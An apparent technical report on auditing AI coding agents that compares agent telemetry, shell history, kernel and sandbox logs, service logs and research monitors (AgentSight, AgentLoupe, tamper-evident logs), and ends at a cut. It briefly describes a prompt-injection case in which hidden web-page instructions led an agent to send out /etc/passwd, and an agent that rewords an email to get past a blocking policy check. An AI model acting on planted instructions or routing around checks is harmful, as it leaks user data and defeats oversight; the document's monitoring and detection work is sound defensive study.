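Claude Code can send the same identifiers with requests to MCP servers it reaches over HTTP. A server that reads them could report that a single `create_invoice` call led to a database change and an email. This would supply much of what the audit log misses about external tools, but only for servers whose operators have added the reporting.

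A script may also start another copy of Claude Code with the `-p` option, for example to summarise the test results. That copy reads `TRACEPARENT` and includes the outer trace's identifier in its events. It needs its own exporter settings, which it can get from the company's managed settings file. When the run ends, Claude Code tries to send any remaining data but stops after a brief time limit, so the last records can be lost if the collector is slow, even after a normal exit. If the script starts a different company's agent, that agent's events are less likely to be linked to the outer trace. *Tracing the Messy Middle* (2026) notes that two common tracing systems don't, by default, share a session's identity across different agent products.

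A program that the agent leaves running in the background keeps the variable and can report spans hours later, but the two o'clock job doesn't have it because `cron` starts the job with a fresh set of environment variables. If a `PreToolUse` hook postpones a tool call, Claude Code adds the call's spans to the trace of the original request when the user resumes the session and the call runs.

A matching identifier is good evidence that two records belong together, but it doesn't prove that one action caused the other. ExecWeave stores association and causation as separate facts. For example, if the agent starts a background web server that attaches the inherited identifier to everything it does, a teammate's request the next day would appear under the agent's tool call. Similarly, interactive Claude Code sessions ignore any inherited `TRACEPARENT` value because it may be left over from an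 unrelated program.

### A request and its effect

For `make deploy`, a log could record the request to run the command, a report that it succeeded, or the new value of the setting on the remote service. Claude Code's decision event records the request, and its result event records the report. Only the setting's value, or a record kept by the service, is direct evidence of the command's effect.

Khan and K S (2026), in *Soei*, measured how often a request and its reported result differ. They analysed 45 real sessions with Microsoft's Copilot agent in VS Code, all from the first author's workstation. The agent made 3,548 requests to edit a file, and 40 of them (1.1 per cent) failed or had no recorded completion. A log written when each request was made would show all 40 as changes to the code. The rate is low, but an investigator could not tell from one of these entries that the edit had failed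 or had no recorded completion.

Even a successful edit may not have the effect the user wanted. Khan and K S estimate that 23.4 per cent of the episodes in which the agent edited code ended without any check after the last edit (95 per cent confidence interval 17.1 to 35.7 per cent). An episode runs from one user message to the next. The estimate comes from rules that sort the agent's actions into checks and other work. An early version of the rules gave a raw figure of 42.1 per cent, partly because it missed some of the agent's quick checks. Later versions lowered it to 25.1 per cent, and a correction for known errors gave the final estimate.

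The study covers one person's work with one product, so the figure may not hold elsewhere. Child processes could also affect the figure. The audit of the rules relied on tool names and shortened command text, where a test that runs inside a Git hook would appear only as `git commit`. Some episodes that seem to have no check may therefore have had one.

According to *Tracing the Messy Middle*, current tracing systems don't link what an agent ran to its later outcomes by default, although a company can add that link itself. For example, a deployment script could read the setting back after changing it and print the value, which Claude Code would then store in the transcript with the rest of the command's output. The developer's script didn't do this, so her colleague has to check the setting's current value on the remote service, find out when it changed, and compare that time with the entry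 for `make deploy`.

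## Records made outside the agent

Software other than the agent program can keep four kinds of records of the session. The developer's shell can keep a history of commands, the operating system or a security tool can record processes and files, a network gateway can record connections, and the remote service can keep its own record. Each includes some of what the agent's log omits, but each also has its own gaps.

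### Shell history

A shell normally saves the commands a person types at its prompt for later reuse. It doesn't normally save the commands inside a script or those an agent passes to a new shell. A plain history file may also lack the time, folder and outcome of each command.

Atuin is a command history program that can store the agent's commands in the same list as the developer's. *AI Agent Hooks*, from Atuin's documentation, explains that Atuin receives the agent's commands through the agent program's hooks. When Claude Code is about to run `npm test`, a hook passes the command to Atuin, which stores it with the time and working directory. A second hook supplies the exit code and duration. Atuin tags the entry `claude-code`, so a reader can distinguish it from commands the developer typed in her terminal.

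Atuin's "author" tag records who ran a command rather than who wrote it. If a developer pastes the model's `git push --force` into her terminal, Atuin lists the command as hers.

Atuin's agent entries come from hooks, so they have the same gaps as any hook log. For Claude Code, Atuin uses the filter `^Bash$`, which misses file edits, web requests and commands run through PowerShell. The hook data from GitHub's Copilot doesn't identify which tool call a command belongs to, so Atuin matches the start and end of a command by session and text, and two identical commands running at once in the same session become one entry. Atuin's plugin for opencode omits commands that the user types after an exclamation mark or in a terminal pane. Atuin refers users to its ordinary shell integration for those.

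A search can also miss entries that exist. Atuin's interactive search hides agents' commands by default, so a colleague who looks there for `npm test` could find nothing even though Atuin recorded every run. The history is stored on the developer's machine, where she can edit it. It is better evidence that she ran a command than that she didn't.

### System-level records

A program has to start other programs, open files and use the network through system calls, which are requests to the kernel, the core of the operating system. A recorder in the kernel can therefore cover commands run by the agent, commands typed by a user and scheduled jobs.

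Linux Audit is a recorder that runs outside the agent. According to Red Hat's *Auditing the system*, it creates entries based on rules that an administrator has written in advance, and it adds no protection of its own. *Ellipsis* (2022), a paper on auditing, explains that the kernel compares a system call with the rules, puts an entry in a buffer if a rule matches, and lets the program continue. A separate program moves the entries from the buffer to storage. If entries arrive faster than this program can move them, the buffer overflows and some are lost.

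The rules determine the coverage, and their titles can mislead. Tenable's *RHEL 9 must audit uses of the "execve" system call* reproduces a security requirement for Red Hat's version of Linux. `execve` is the system call that loads a program, so a reader might expect an entry for every program. The rule has two conditions, though:

```
-C uid!=euid -F euid=0
```

The requirement to audit `execve` covers only programs that run with root's rights although the account that started them isn't root. This suits its purpose, which is to detect misuse of privileged functions. The rule would record `sudo systemctl restart web`, because `sudo` gains root's rights as it starts, but not `npm test` or any of the 15 processes behind `make test`. A company could meet the requirement, describe itself as auditing `execve`, and still have no record of the script that uploaded the test report.

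Endpoint security tools, which many companies install to detect attacks, commonly record each new process with its command text, account and parent process, and send the entries to a central server. These tools mostly can't tell the agent's commands from the developer's, as Elastic complains, but the parent process helps in some cases. A command run by Claude Code descends from the `claude` process, while one typed in a separate terminal descends from that terminal. Claude Code also starts the commands a developer types in its shell mode, so the parent process doesn't distinguish those from the agent's tool calls.

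Newer recorders often use eBPF, a Linux feature that runs small monitoring programs inside the kernel. The kernel checks each program before loading it and rejects any it can't verify as safe. An eBPF program can run whenever a process starts or opens a file, and it can discard irrelevant events before they take up space in a log.

All of these recorders stop at the edge of the machine, and they don't show why a process ran.

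### Network gateways and sandbox logs

A network gateway is a program or device that a machine's outgoing connections pass through. It logs connections from every program behind it, no matter who started the program, but it doesn't record work that stays on the machine. If a connection is encrypted, the gateway can usually log the destination, the time and the amount of data, but it has to decrypt the traffic to log the request itself.

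A sandbox can combine a gateway with other records. NVIDIA's OpenShell runs an agent in a restricted environment, and a separate component, the supervisor, checks its connections. NVIDIA's *Sandbox Logging* explains the format of the entries. If `make deploy` ran in such a sandbox, the log might contain these two constructed lines:

```
14:31:07Z OCSF NET:OPEN [INFO] ALLOWED /usr/bin/curl(412) -> config.example.com:443 [policy:deploy_api engine:opa]
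14:31:07Z OCSF HTTP:PUT [INFO] ALLOWED PUT https://config.example.com/v1/settings/timeout [policy:deploy_api engine:opa]
```

OCSF is an open format for security events. The `NET:OPEN` line records that `curl`, running as process 412, connected to the remote service. The `HTTP:PUT` line appears only if the supervisor inspects the request, and it shows that the script changed a setting named `timeout`. Neither line includes the new value or the command `make deploy`.

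The supervisor also records some of its own gaps. If a program sends a binary message over a WebSocket, a type of long-lived connection, the inspection software passes it on without inspecting it, and the supervisor can log that this happened. Without that entry, a reader would have to guess whether a message had gone through.

Events about file restrictions go to a separate log, so a company that collects only the supervisor's JSON file doesn't receive them. Process entries name OpenShell's launcher as the acting program and may not include every compiler that `make` starts. NVIDIA's *OCSF JSON Export* describes collection as "best-effort, not a guarantee of complete audit history". When the queue for console output reaches 1,024 lines, the supervisor drops new lines so that logging can't delay its security checks. It keeps only three daily files, so a company has to copy them elsewhere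 to keep older entries.

### The log of the service acted upon

A service can record changes where they happen. If it logs old and new values, its log can show what `make deploy` changed.

Services are less well placed to tell which software sent a request, and GitHub has added fields for this. GitHub's *Audit log events for agents* lists four that matter here:

| Field | What it contains |
|---|---|
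| `action` | What happened, such as `pull_request.create` |
| `actor_is_agent` | Whether an AI agent performed the action |
| `agent_session_id` | The agent session that produced the event, if there was one |
| `user` | The person who initiated the event |

The fields identify the agent and the person separately, which a single account name can't do. An investigator who finds an unexpected pull request can use the session identifier to find the session and read what the user asked for. Enterprise owners can view 180 days of agent activity.

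GitHub documents these fields together with a filter for its own agent, Copilot. When Claude Code pushes with the developer's stored credentials, the event probably lists only the developer, so a missing agent field doesn't prove that a person acted. The session identifier is GitHub's own and won't match the one in Claude Code's telemetry.

### AgentSight

The agent's log records the request behind a command but not the processes that followed. A system-level record shows those processes without the request, so a system monitor can't tell an agent writing a data analysis script from one writing malware. Zheng and colleagues built AgentSight, a monitor that records both the agent's conversation with the model and the activity of its processes, then links them.

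The conversation is encrypted on the network, so AgentSight reads it inside the machine, as the encryption library receives text to encrypt or returns decrypted text. It uses eBPF to attach to the library's `SSL_write` and `SSL_read` functions, and reassembles replies that arrive in pieces. It requires no change to the agent program.

A second eBPF program builds a process tree from forks and execs, and passes on events only from the agent and its descendants. These events include program starts, file openings and network connections.

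AgentSight then links a reply from the model to later events by three signals:

1. Process lineage: the process descends from the agent program.
2. Temporal proximity: the event follows the reply within a window of 100 to 500 milliseconds.
3. Argument matching: a file name, web address or command in the reply also appears in the system call.

For `npm test` in automatic mode, all three signals (lineage, matching text and timing) would probably be present. A reply contains the command, and moments later a descendant of Claude Code starts `npm` with the argument `test`. If the developer takes ten seconds to approve the call, the command starts outside the time window, leaving only lineage and the matching text. A compiler that `make` starts a minute into a build may have only lineage.

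Finally, AgentSight gives the linked events to another language model, which describes any suspicious behaviour and assigns a confidence score.

Zheng and colleagues tried AgentSight on three cases. In one, they asked an agent to download and build a C project. The project's README directed the agent to a web page with hidden instructions, and the agent read the system file `/etc/passwd` and sent it to an outside server. AgentSight recorded 521 events and merged them into 37, covering the chain from the web page to the transfer. The reviewing model gave a high attack score because the actions didn't fit the stated task.

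In the second case, an agent kept calling a search tool with the wrong arguments and getting the same error. The reviewing model identified the loop and its cause. In the third, six agents worked together on one software project and produced 3,153 events after merging. The trace showed them waiting for each other and retrying because of locked files.

These cases show that the links can help an investigator, but Zheng and colleagues don't report how many links were false or missed. They describe the causal links as definitive, even though the three signals are rules of thumb.

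AgentSight's effect on running time was measured by timing Claude Code on three tasks, each run three times with AgentSight and three times without it. *AgentLoupe* (Bao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) repeated similar tasks on another machine, with five runs each.

| Task | Without AgentSight | With AgentSight | Added time | Added time in the repeat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading a code repository | 127.98 s | 132.33 s | 3.4% | 4.5% |
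| Writing code | 22.54 s | 23.64 s | 4.9% | 2.5% |
| Compiling | 92.40 s | 92.72 s | 0.4% | 1.7% |

Zheng and colleagues summarise their result as an overhead of less than 3 per cent. The average was 2.9 per cent, but two of the three tasks exceeded 3 per cent. The repeat produced the same average, but a different task had the highest overhead. The model's response time varies between runs, so the figures for single tasks are probably noisy, and it is safer to rely on an average of a few per cent.

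AgentSight's coverage is also limited. According to Zheng and colleagues' documentation, its eBPF capture requires Linux and administrator rights. Claude Code includes its own copy of the encryption library, so AgentSight has to find the encryption functions inside Claude Code's program file. It does this automatically when it launches the agent, but it needs the file's location to attach to a running session. AgentSight can't capture Cursor through eBPF, so it reads Cursor's session files instead. For Cursor, the company therefore gets a more convenient view of the agent's own record but no independent check on it.

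### Joining the records

To connect `make deploy` with the changed setting, the colleague needs something the entries have in common. She can use process ancestry, time, a session or request identifier, or trace context (identifiers that one program passes to the next).

Process ancestry works well while a command is running. It is less reliable afterwards because Linux reuses the numbers of finished processes. Process 412 could be `curl` at 14:31 and a text editor at 16:00, so matching records requires the start time as well as the process number. Ancestry also fails for detached work, such as a container started by a background service or a job run by `cron`.

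Bao and colleagues point out that AgentSight can't link a `cron` job to the agent, because the job is outside the agent's process tree and starts long after the time window has closed. Their program, AgentLoupe, attaches a label to each exchange with the model and copies the label to the processes and files that result from that exchange. In one test, an agent wrote a script and a `cron` entry. The label stayed on the script file. When `cron` later ran the script, the new process received the label, and the trace led back to the exchange.

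*Agent-Warden* (Cui, Gu and colleagues, 2026) similarly follows files without reading the model's messages. A process marks any file it writes to, and the file marks any process that reads it.

Both methods could connect the two o'clock job to the agent's session, but they can also connect unrelated activity. If a backup program reads `auth.ts` at night, it may receive a mark because the agent edited the file that afternoon. Cui and colleagues therefore treat a mark as a sign of possible influence, not proof that data moved. Bao and colleagues haven't measured how many of their links are false or missing.

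Time is the easiest key for matching the records, but clocks can differ. If the remote service's clock is 40 seconds slow, its log may place the new setting before the command that caused it. One log may also use local time and the other UTC. An event that appears in both logs can be used to find the difference. If the developer's machine shows a connection at 14:31:07 and the service shows the matching request at 14:30:27, the colleague can add 40 seconds to the service's other timestamps. She still can't use time alone to separate two deployments in the same minute.

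Session identifiers are more precise, though each system has its own. On the Linux audit mailing list, a maintainer of the software who signs as Steve explains that each login receives a session number, which every process in that login inherits. The number distinguishes two people logged in to the same account at once. Like the login identifier, it doesn't distinguish the developer from her agent. Claude Code's telemetry uses a different session identifier, so someone has to record the two together before an incident.

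Shared accounts cause a similar problem at the remote service. If three developers deploy with one access token, the service's log records the token's account but not which developer used it. The colleague would have to use the time, the sending address or the record of a particular request to work out who deployed.

OpenShell assigns an identifier to each request that its supervisor inspects, writes it in its own records and returns it in the reply's `x-openshell-request-id` header. If the deployment script logs that header, the colleague can match the script's entry to the supervisor's exactly, without comparing clocks. According to NVIDIA's *Observability Overview*, when an administrator turns on the relay for the agent's own traces, the supervisor adds the sandbox's identifier to them, which provides another link.

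Trace context is weaker evidence when it comes from the agent's side, because any program can send any identifier. OpenShell's supervisor therefore starts its own trace and keeps the agent's trace identifier as an untrusted link. NVIDIA also warns against drawing conclusions from a missing trace identifier in its gateway records, since the caller can decide whether to include a request in tracing.

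Encryption hides many of these keys from a gateway. If two programs contact the same service at the same moment, a gateway that can't decrypt the traffic records two connections but no web address, request identifier or trace context to match. A record of which process opened each connection can distinguish the programs, but not several requests within one connection.

### Agent logs, file events and build results

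Khan and K S designed Soei to combine an agent's log with events from the file system, the version history and automated builds. The prototype reads only the Copilot transcripts, so the study offers a design for combining the sources and a warning about the difficulties.

The most important difficulty is working out the order of events. Suppose the agent log records the last edit at 14:05:10 and the build server records a successful test starting at 14:05:08. If the clocks agree, the test may have missed the edit. If the build server's clock is five seconds slow, the test started after the edit. Khan and K S propose hybrid logical clocks, which add a counter to the ordinary time so that a message can't appear to arrive before it was sent. This requires the programs to exchange their clock values. The prototype instead uses ordinary time and each entry's position in its file.

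Content-based identifiers avoid some of the problems with comparing timestamps. Git gives every commit an identifier based on its contents, and a build can record which commit it tested. If that commit contains the agent's final edit, the build tested the edit, regardless of the timestamps.

The design also includes a rule for sources that disagree. It ranks observation above the agent's report for statements about the world and below it for statements about intent. If Copilot reports a successful edit but a file monitor shows that the file never changed, Soei should rely on the monitor. The monitor can't record the purpose of an edit, so that information has to come from the conversation.

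Khan and K S found 24 pairs of sessions in which one session read a file that the other had last changed. A rule that linked sessions less than ten minutes apart flagged seven pairs, and six of those were among the 24. It missed the other 18 because the typical gap between writing and reading was 8.8 days.

The figure of 24 is an imperfect reference because Khan and K S matched files by path, and a person could have overwritten a file between the two sessions. Still, the result is a good reason not to treat a lack of activity within ten minutes as evidence that two sessions were unrelated.

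A company that combines the sources should keep the original entries so it can correct a link when another record arrives, such as a late build result.

### Cost, volume and privacy

Recording every program start can overwhelm a busy machine. Red Hat's *High load and slowness due to execve, execveat audit rules* describes a system that had lost more than 1.2 billion audit records. According to the manual page *auditctl(8)*, an administrator can see the number of lost records with `auditctl -s`. The administrator can tell from this number that the log is incomplete, but not which events are missing.

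A larger buffer helps with short bursts, but not with sustained overload. *Auditing Frameworks Need Resource Isolation* (2023) tested three recorders with the largest buffers the machine could support, while programs generated 1.6 million events per second on each processor core. Linux Audit lost 99 per cent of the events, Sysdig 88 per cent and LTTng 52 per cent. Ordinary development work generates far fewer events, so a company should not expect losses this high. But the results show that a system-level record can lose a large share of the events it is meant to capture when the machine is busiest.

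Following files as well as processes added more time than AgentSight's method in some tests. Bao and colleagues measured up to 8 per cent of added time for AgentLoupe, while Cui and colleagues measured 0.2 to 3.5 per cent for Agent-Warden on different workloads.

Traces can also grow quickly. For OpenShell's supervisor, NVIDIA estimates the number of spans per second as R × (1 + S), where R is the number of inspected requests per second and S is the average number of steps within each. By this formula, 20 requests per second with five steps each would produce 120 spans per second, or more than 10 million a day.

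Privacy is the harder limit on recording more activity. A system-level recorder that captures the two o'clock job also captures everything else on the machine, including work unrelated to the agent. AgentSight reduces this intrusion by filtering for the agent's descendant processes, but that filter also excludes the job.

Recorders that keep content also collect secrets. AgentSight can store prompts, replies and request headers, and Zheng and colleagues tell users to treat its database as sensitive. GitHub has a preview feature that streams the bodies of Copilot requests and responses to a company, up to 1 MB per record. Khan and K S found text resembling passwords or access keys in 1,326 transcript records, from 16 of the 45 sessions. Only 44 of those records were user prompts. The agent had repeated secrets in its own messages and in tool-call arguments.

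Soei removes content before storing anything. Its ledger was 20 per cent of the size of the transcripts, and a search of it for the same patterns found none. Removing content lowers the ledger's fidelity, since without command text it can't show which setting a command changed.

For most companies, the service's log is the best place to start, because the service often keeps one already and records it closest to where the agent's actions take effect. Recording program starts, but not file contents or network traffic, is a reasonable second step. Capturing the model's messages outside the agent program is harder to justify permanently, since the transcript already has most of them.

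### The five actions in each record

The table applies these recorders to the developer's session. It assumes she works in Claude Code on Linux with event export and detail logging on, uses Atuin with its agent hooks, and connects through a company gateway. The table uses a gateway rather than a sandbox because a sandbox would have changed the session; the restart and the scheduled job would have happened inside it, if at all. The system-level recorder covers all program starts on the machine. "Partly" means the record has evidence of the action but lacks something the colleague needs.

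| Action | Agent log | Shell history | System-level record | Network gateway | Log of the service |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The agent runs `npm test` | Yes, if the event reaches the collector | Yes, if the hook fires | Yes, with child processes, unless the buffer overflows | No, unless the tests use the network | No, because no outside service is involved |
| 2. The developer types `git push` in the input box | No tool event, though the transcript has the command | No, unless she types it in a terminal that Atuin covers | Yes, but not whether she or the agent requested it | Partly: the connection, and the request only if the gateway decrypts it | Yes, under her account, if the host logs pushes |
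| 3. The agent restarts a service with `sudo` | Partly: command and outcome, but not the password prompt | Partly: command and exit code, but not the password prompt | Partly: `sudo` and `systemctl`, but not the password prompt | No, because the restart is local | Partly: the start-up time, if the web service logs it |
| 4. `make deploy` changes a remote setting | Partly: the command, but not the setting | Partly: the command, but not the setting | Partly: the script and its processes, but not the remote change | Partly: the connection, and the request only if the gateway decrypts it | Yes, if it logs configuration changes, under the token's account |
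| 5. The scheduled job runs at two in the morning | No, only the earlier `make deploy` | No, because `cron` doesn't use the developer's shell prompt | Yes, if the recorder isn't limited to the agent's descendants | Partly, and only if the job uses the network | No, unless the job contacts a service that logs requests |

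## Measuring coverage and deciding what the log can prove

The colleague now knows which recorders could have an entry for each of the developer's five actions, but not how often an entry that should exist is missing. Without that figure, she can't tell what an empty search result means.

### Coverage and fidelity as numbers

Nian and colleagues give a formula for coverage, which they call the action coverage rate, and another for record fidelity:

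```
action coverage rate = relevant actions with at least one recorded field
                       ÷ all relevant actions

record fidelity      = average over the covered actions of
                       (needed fields recorded ÷ needed fields)
```

Each organisation decides which actions are relevant. Suppose 50 relevant actions take place on the developer's machine in one afternoon. The agent initiates 20 of them, the developer types 12 commands, scripts start 15 programs, and scheduled jobs run three times. The company's log of agent-initiated commands records 19 of the agent's 20 actions, with one entry for each.

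The log recorded 19 of the 20 actions inside its coverage boundary, or 95 per cent, and 19 of all 50 relevant actions on the machine, or 38 per cent. Both figures are correct, so a company that publishes either one has to say which actions it counted. The missing agent command is an in-scope loss, perhaps caused by a hook filter. Repairing the fault could raise the first figure to 100 per cent but the second only to 40 per cent, because the other 30 actions need a different recorder.

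For fidelity, suppose the company needs six fields for each action: the time, the account, the command, the source of the approval, the outcome and what the command changed. Fifteen of the 19 entries have five of these fields, and four have three, so fidelity is 76 per cent. A reader needs both fidelity and coverage because the fidelity formula ignores actions without an entry. If the company deleted its four worst entries, fidelity would rise to 83 per cent, while coverage of the agent's commands would fall to 75 per cent.

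A log can include every action and still lack context. In one of Nian and colleagues' examples, an agent sends an email after a person approves it. The log omits that a policy check blocked an earlier version and that the agent then changed the text and tried again. An auditor can't tell whether the email was routine or a way around the check. Nian and colleagues therefore divide a session into phases, such as a retry, an approval or a handover to another agent, and measure the share of phases visible in the log, which they call lifecycle coverage. They also add up the length of the missing phases, because a single missing phase could contain one step or a thousand.

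Nian and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in lifecycle coverage. If a log has no approval phase, a reader may not be able to tell whether approval was never given or was given but not recorded. Separate entries for the start and end of each phase might solve this. Claude Code's `tool_decision` event largely removes the doubt for permission decisions.

### Rules that the log can't decide

Auditors often want to know whether an agent followed a particular rule. Nian and colleagues allow three verdicts: the agent complied, it violated the rule, or the log doesn't contain enough information to decide.

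Suppose a company requires a person to approve every deployment to production, the system its customers use. Its log has 10,000 entries for `make deploy`, each with the time, the account and the source of the permission decision. None of them shows whether the deployment went to production or to a test system, because the deployment script reads the destination from a file. For 4,000 of the entries, the source is `config`, so nobody answered a prompt. All of these could be violations, or all could be harmless deployments to the test system, and more entries in the same format would not show which.

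Nian and colleagues prove that if a rule requires a field that appears in none of the entries relevant to it, the rule is undecidable no matter how many events the company logs. This follows because a verdict requires each needed field to appear in at least one of those entries.

They say this isn't a deep result, and it depends on which fields count as required. In the example, a person approved the other 6,000 deployments, so those complied wherever they went. The company can't say whether every deployment followed the rule, but an auditor can clear more than half of them and concentrate on the rest.

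Nian and colleagues also measure the share of rules that a log can decide. If a company has ten rules and its log has enough fields to check seven of them, it scores 70 per cent. If its dashboard counts only violations, the other three rules will show zero, just like a rule that everyone obeyed, so the dashboard should list undecidable rules separately. The measure covers only rules that software can check mechanically, not those that require judgement, such as "do not disclose information that could identify a customer".

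A company should therefore write down its rules before it chooses which fields to log, because later analysis can't recover information that left no trace anywhere.

### Three studies behind the argument

Nian and colleagues argue that most agent systems are hard to audit and that keeping better records is practical. They support this with three studies, all using their own team's tools.

The first used Agent Audit, a program that examines source code without running it. In six open-source agent projects, including OpenHands and SWE-agent, it reported 617 security findings and rated 269 of them critical. About 64 per cent concerned tools that accept unchecked input from the model. A finding is a warning and can be a false alarm, so 617 is not a count of confirmed faults. Only 134 were in the highest confidence tier. When the team scanned another project, OpenClaw, with a later version, automatic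 sorting marked 615 of 680 findings as probable false positives. Most of those reflected a deliberate design choice in OpenClaw, so the same rate may not apply to the six projects.

The study also didn't measure logging. Nian and colleagues infer that projects with basic security gaps are unlikely to keep trustworthy records. This is plausible, but a project could have insecure tools and a thorough log.

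The second study tested Aegis, which checks each tool call before it runs and writes a signed record. Aegis blocked all 48 prepared attacks and raised false alarms on 1.2 per cent of 500 harmless calls. Over 1,000 calls, the median delay was 8.3 milliseconds, and 99 per cent of delays were 23.1 milliseconds or less. A model typically takes between one and 30 seconds to reply, so a developer would not notice the added delay. This is good evidence that speed is no reason to avoid detailed records of tool calls. The study doesn't show what share of all actions on a machine such a record would include.

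The third study tested a method that investigators could use when the logs are missing. The method uses a secret key to slightly shift each agent's choice of words as it writes. Someone with the key can later estimate which agent wrote each part of a text. In tests with four to six agents, the method attributed 82 to 87 per cent of the text correctly. In a harder test, which removed all identifying information, it scored between 21.5 and 24.5 per cent, while the comparison methods scored at most 4.2 per cent. The lower result is hard to interpret because a random choice among four agents would be right a quarter of the time, although the study may use a stricter measure on which guessing would score lower.

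The method wouldn't help the developer's colleague, because it identifies the author of a text, not the commands that ran. It also requires control over how the model picks its words, which a company using a hosted model usually doesn't have.

Nian and colleagues didn't fully audit any single system, and they examined no commercial products. They also don't say what coverage rate is good enough. A company has to test its own log to find out how complete it is.

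### Testing a log with known actions

The coverage formula needs a total that doesn't come from the log. The company can supply one by performing a known set of actions and counting how many appear:

1. List every route by which an action can happen. The list should include the agent's shell, its other tools, subagents, external tool servers, the input box, other terminals, `sudo`, scripts that a command starts, scheduled jobs and remote services. Write down in advance which routes should produce an entry.
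2. Give each test action its own marker, such as a file named `seed-017`, and keep a separate list of the markers and times.
3. Perform the actions on each type of machine and in each type of session that the log is supposed to cover.
4. Wait for the last batch of events to arrive, then search the central database for each marker.
5. Count the actions that have an entry, route by route, and check which of the needed fields each entry contains.

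The tester has to check which commands ran. If she asks the agent to run 20 commands, the model might combine two of them in one tool call or leave one out. If each command creates a file with its own marker, she can count the files to see how many commands ran.

To test whether the log records a child process, the tester should give that process a marker that doesn't appear in the command that starts it. Suppose the agent runs `make seed-031`, which starts a script that creates a file named `seed-031`. A search for `seed-031` will find the entry for `make`, and the tester may wrongly conclude that the log recorded the script. The tester should also count actions rather than log lines.

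If the company runs 60 test actions that the log should record, and all 60 have entries, the true miss rate could still be above zero. With a miss rate of p, the chance of a clean result is (1 − p)^60, which is 4.6 per cent when p is 5 per cent. Higher miss rates make a clean result even less likely, so the company can say with 95 per cent confidence that the miss rate is no higher than about 5 per cent. Dividing three by the number of test actions gives approximately the same limit. Lowering the limit to 1 per cent takes about 300 actions without a miss.

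This calculation assumes that the log is equally likely to miss any action, but many logging faults affect only one route. For example, a hook filter that omits PowerShell loses every command on some Windows machines and none on a Mac. If the company spreads its 60 actions evenly over six routes, it tests each route only ten times. Even if the log records all ten actions on a route, that result is compatible with a miss rate of up to 26 per cent for that route.

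A few test actions on every route are enough to find a filter that never matches. Finding occasional losses, such as events that a crash destroys before delivery, requires many more actions. The company should repeat the test after each update to the agent program, because an update can change when a hook runs.

The 95 per cent figure in the earlier example is exact for that afternoon but a rough estimate for others, since one miss in 20 is compatible with a miss rate anywhere from about 0.1 to 25 per cent.

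### Claims that something did not happen

Suppose the log has a successful result event for `git push --force` at 14:09 on Tuesday. If the entry is authentic, it is strong evidence that the agent ran the command, even if the log missed half of the day's other actions. A search that doesn't find the command is much harder to interpret.

*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) gives a formal argument for this difference. If an agent stayed within its permissions one day and exceeded them another day without leaving an entry for the violation, the company could hand an auditor identical logs for both days, so the log can't support a claim that the agent complied. But one authenticated entry for a forbidden action, together with a complete list of the permissions granted, is enough to disprove that claim.

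To conclude from the log that the agent did not run a forced push on Tuesday, the colleague has to establish that:

- the log covers every route by which the agent could have done it, including a script that another command started;
- the recorder was working on every relevant machine all day, and its events reached the database;
- a recent test puts an upper limit on the miss rate;
- the entries include the full command text, so that she would recognise a forced push;
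- nobody has changed or deleted entries, and the retention period hasn't ended;
- her search used the right product labels, time zone and row limit.

She can partly check the second condition by searching the log for something she knows happened. If the log has entries for the agent's test runs throughout Tuesday, the recorder was probably working. If it has no entries between noon and four o'clock, she can conclude little about those hours from the lack of a forced-push entry.

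If she can't establish all of these conditions, she can report that the log has no entry for a forced push, but not that no forced push happened.

The size of the difference depends on coverage. Suppose other evidence suggests a 20 per cent chance that the agent ran a forced push. If the log records 95 per cent of the agent's commands, an empty search lowers the chance to about 1 per cent. Now suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that anyone or anything on the machine ran one. With overall coverage of 38 per cent, the same empty search lowers it only to about 13 per cent. (Both results assume that the log is as likely to record a forced push as any other action in the group.)

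### What a signature protects

One of the colleague's conditions is that nobody has changed the log. Nian and colleagues rank the protection against changes on four levels:

| Level | Protection | What it means for a reader |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | Someone could have edited an entry without leaving a trace |
| 1 | Append-only | Nobody can delete or reorder entries, but no calculation ties them together |
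| 2 | Hash-chained | A change to one entry breaks its link with the next |
| 3 | Signed | An outsider can check the entries without relying on the system that wrote them |

A hash is a short value calculated from data, and any change to the data changes the hash. Claude Code's transcript is at level 0 because the developer can edit it. The level of events in a central database depends on who can edit the database.

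*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) describes a prototype with stronger protection. Each entry contains the hash of the entry before it. After every 100 entries, the recorder combines their hashes into a single value. It then signs a message containing that value and publishes the message on a blockchain, a public ledger that the company can't rewrite. The entries stay private, but an outsider who receives one can check whether its hash was included in the published value.

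A test of the design edited, deleted and reordered entries at ten positions in a synthetic log of 10,000 entries. An ordinary log showed no sign of any change. A hash chain alone exposed all the reordering but only nine of the ten edits and nine of the ten deletions. It missed the edit and the deletion of the last entry because no later entry contained that entry's hash. Combining the hashes in batches exposed those too. Publication on the blockchain also exposed a second, conflicting version of the log that would look consistent on its own.

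These results come from single runs on invented data, but they follow from how hashes work, so real data is unlikely to change them much. Recording an event took only about 48 microseconds, compared with 20 for an ordinary log. Publishing the values for 100,000 events would cost about $2.30 on a low-cost network, at the prices Bindschaedler and colleagues assumed.

The deletions in this test removed entries that the recorder had already written. Bindschaedler and colleagues say explicitly that they don't aim for completeness. If an action bypasses the recorder, the log has no entry for it and all the hashes are still correct. In the example with 19 entries, the recorder could chain and sign all 19, and every check would succeed even though the twentieth command was never recorded.

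*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* cites an experiment in which researchers introduced 28 omissions and fabrications into an agent program's records. A hash chain over the program's own log flagged none of them, while a log kept outside the program flagged all 28. The number of cases is small, but the result makes sense because a second recorder has its own evidence of an action and can reveal a missing entry.

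Bindschaedler and colleagues suggest running the recorder on protected hardware that can prove to an outsider which code is running. A reader could then check that the company hadn't altered the part of the agent program that handles tool calls. They haven't built this, and it wouldn't make the log cover more actions. A command the developer types in a separate terminal would still have no entry.

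A signature can only reveal changes made after the log was signed. If a company signs Tuesday's log on Friday, a reader can't use the signature to tell whether anyone changed the log between Tuesday and Friday.

### A coverage statement

A company can publish a short statement beside its log, so that readers don't have to rediscover these limits during an incident. Nian and colleagues propose a similar document, the Auditability Card, with six questions. They ask which actions and phases the system records, which rules an auditor can check, who was responsible, what protects the record and what happens when logs are missing. The card doesn't ask for test results or for periods of known loss, which a reader needs before drawing a conclusion from a missing entry. This constructed example includes both:

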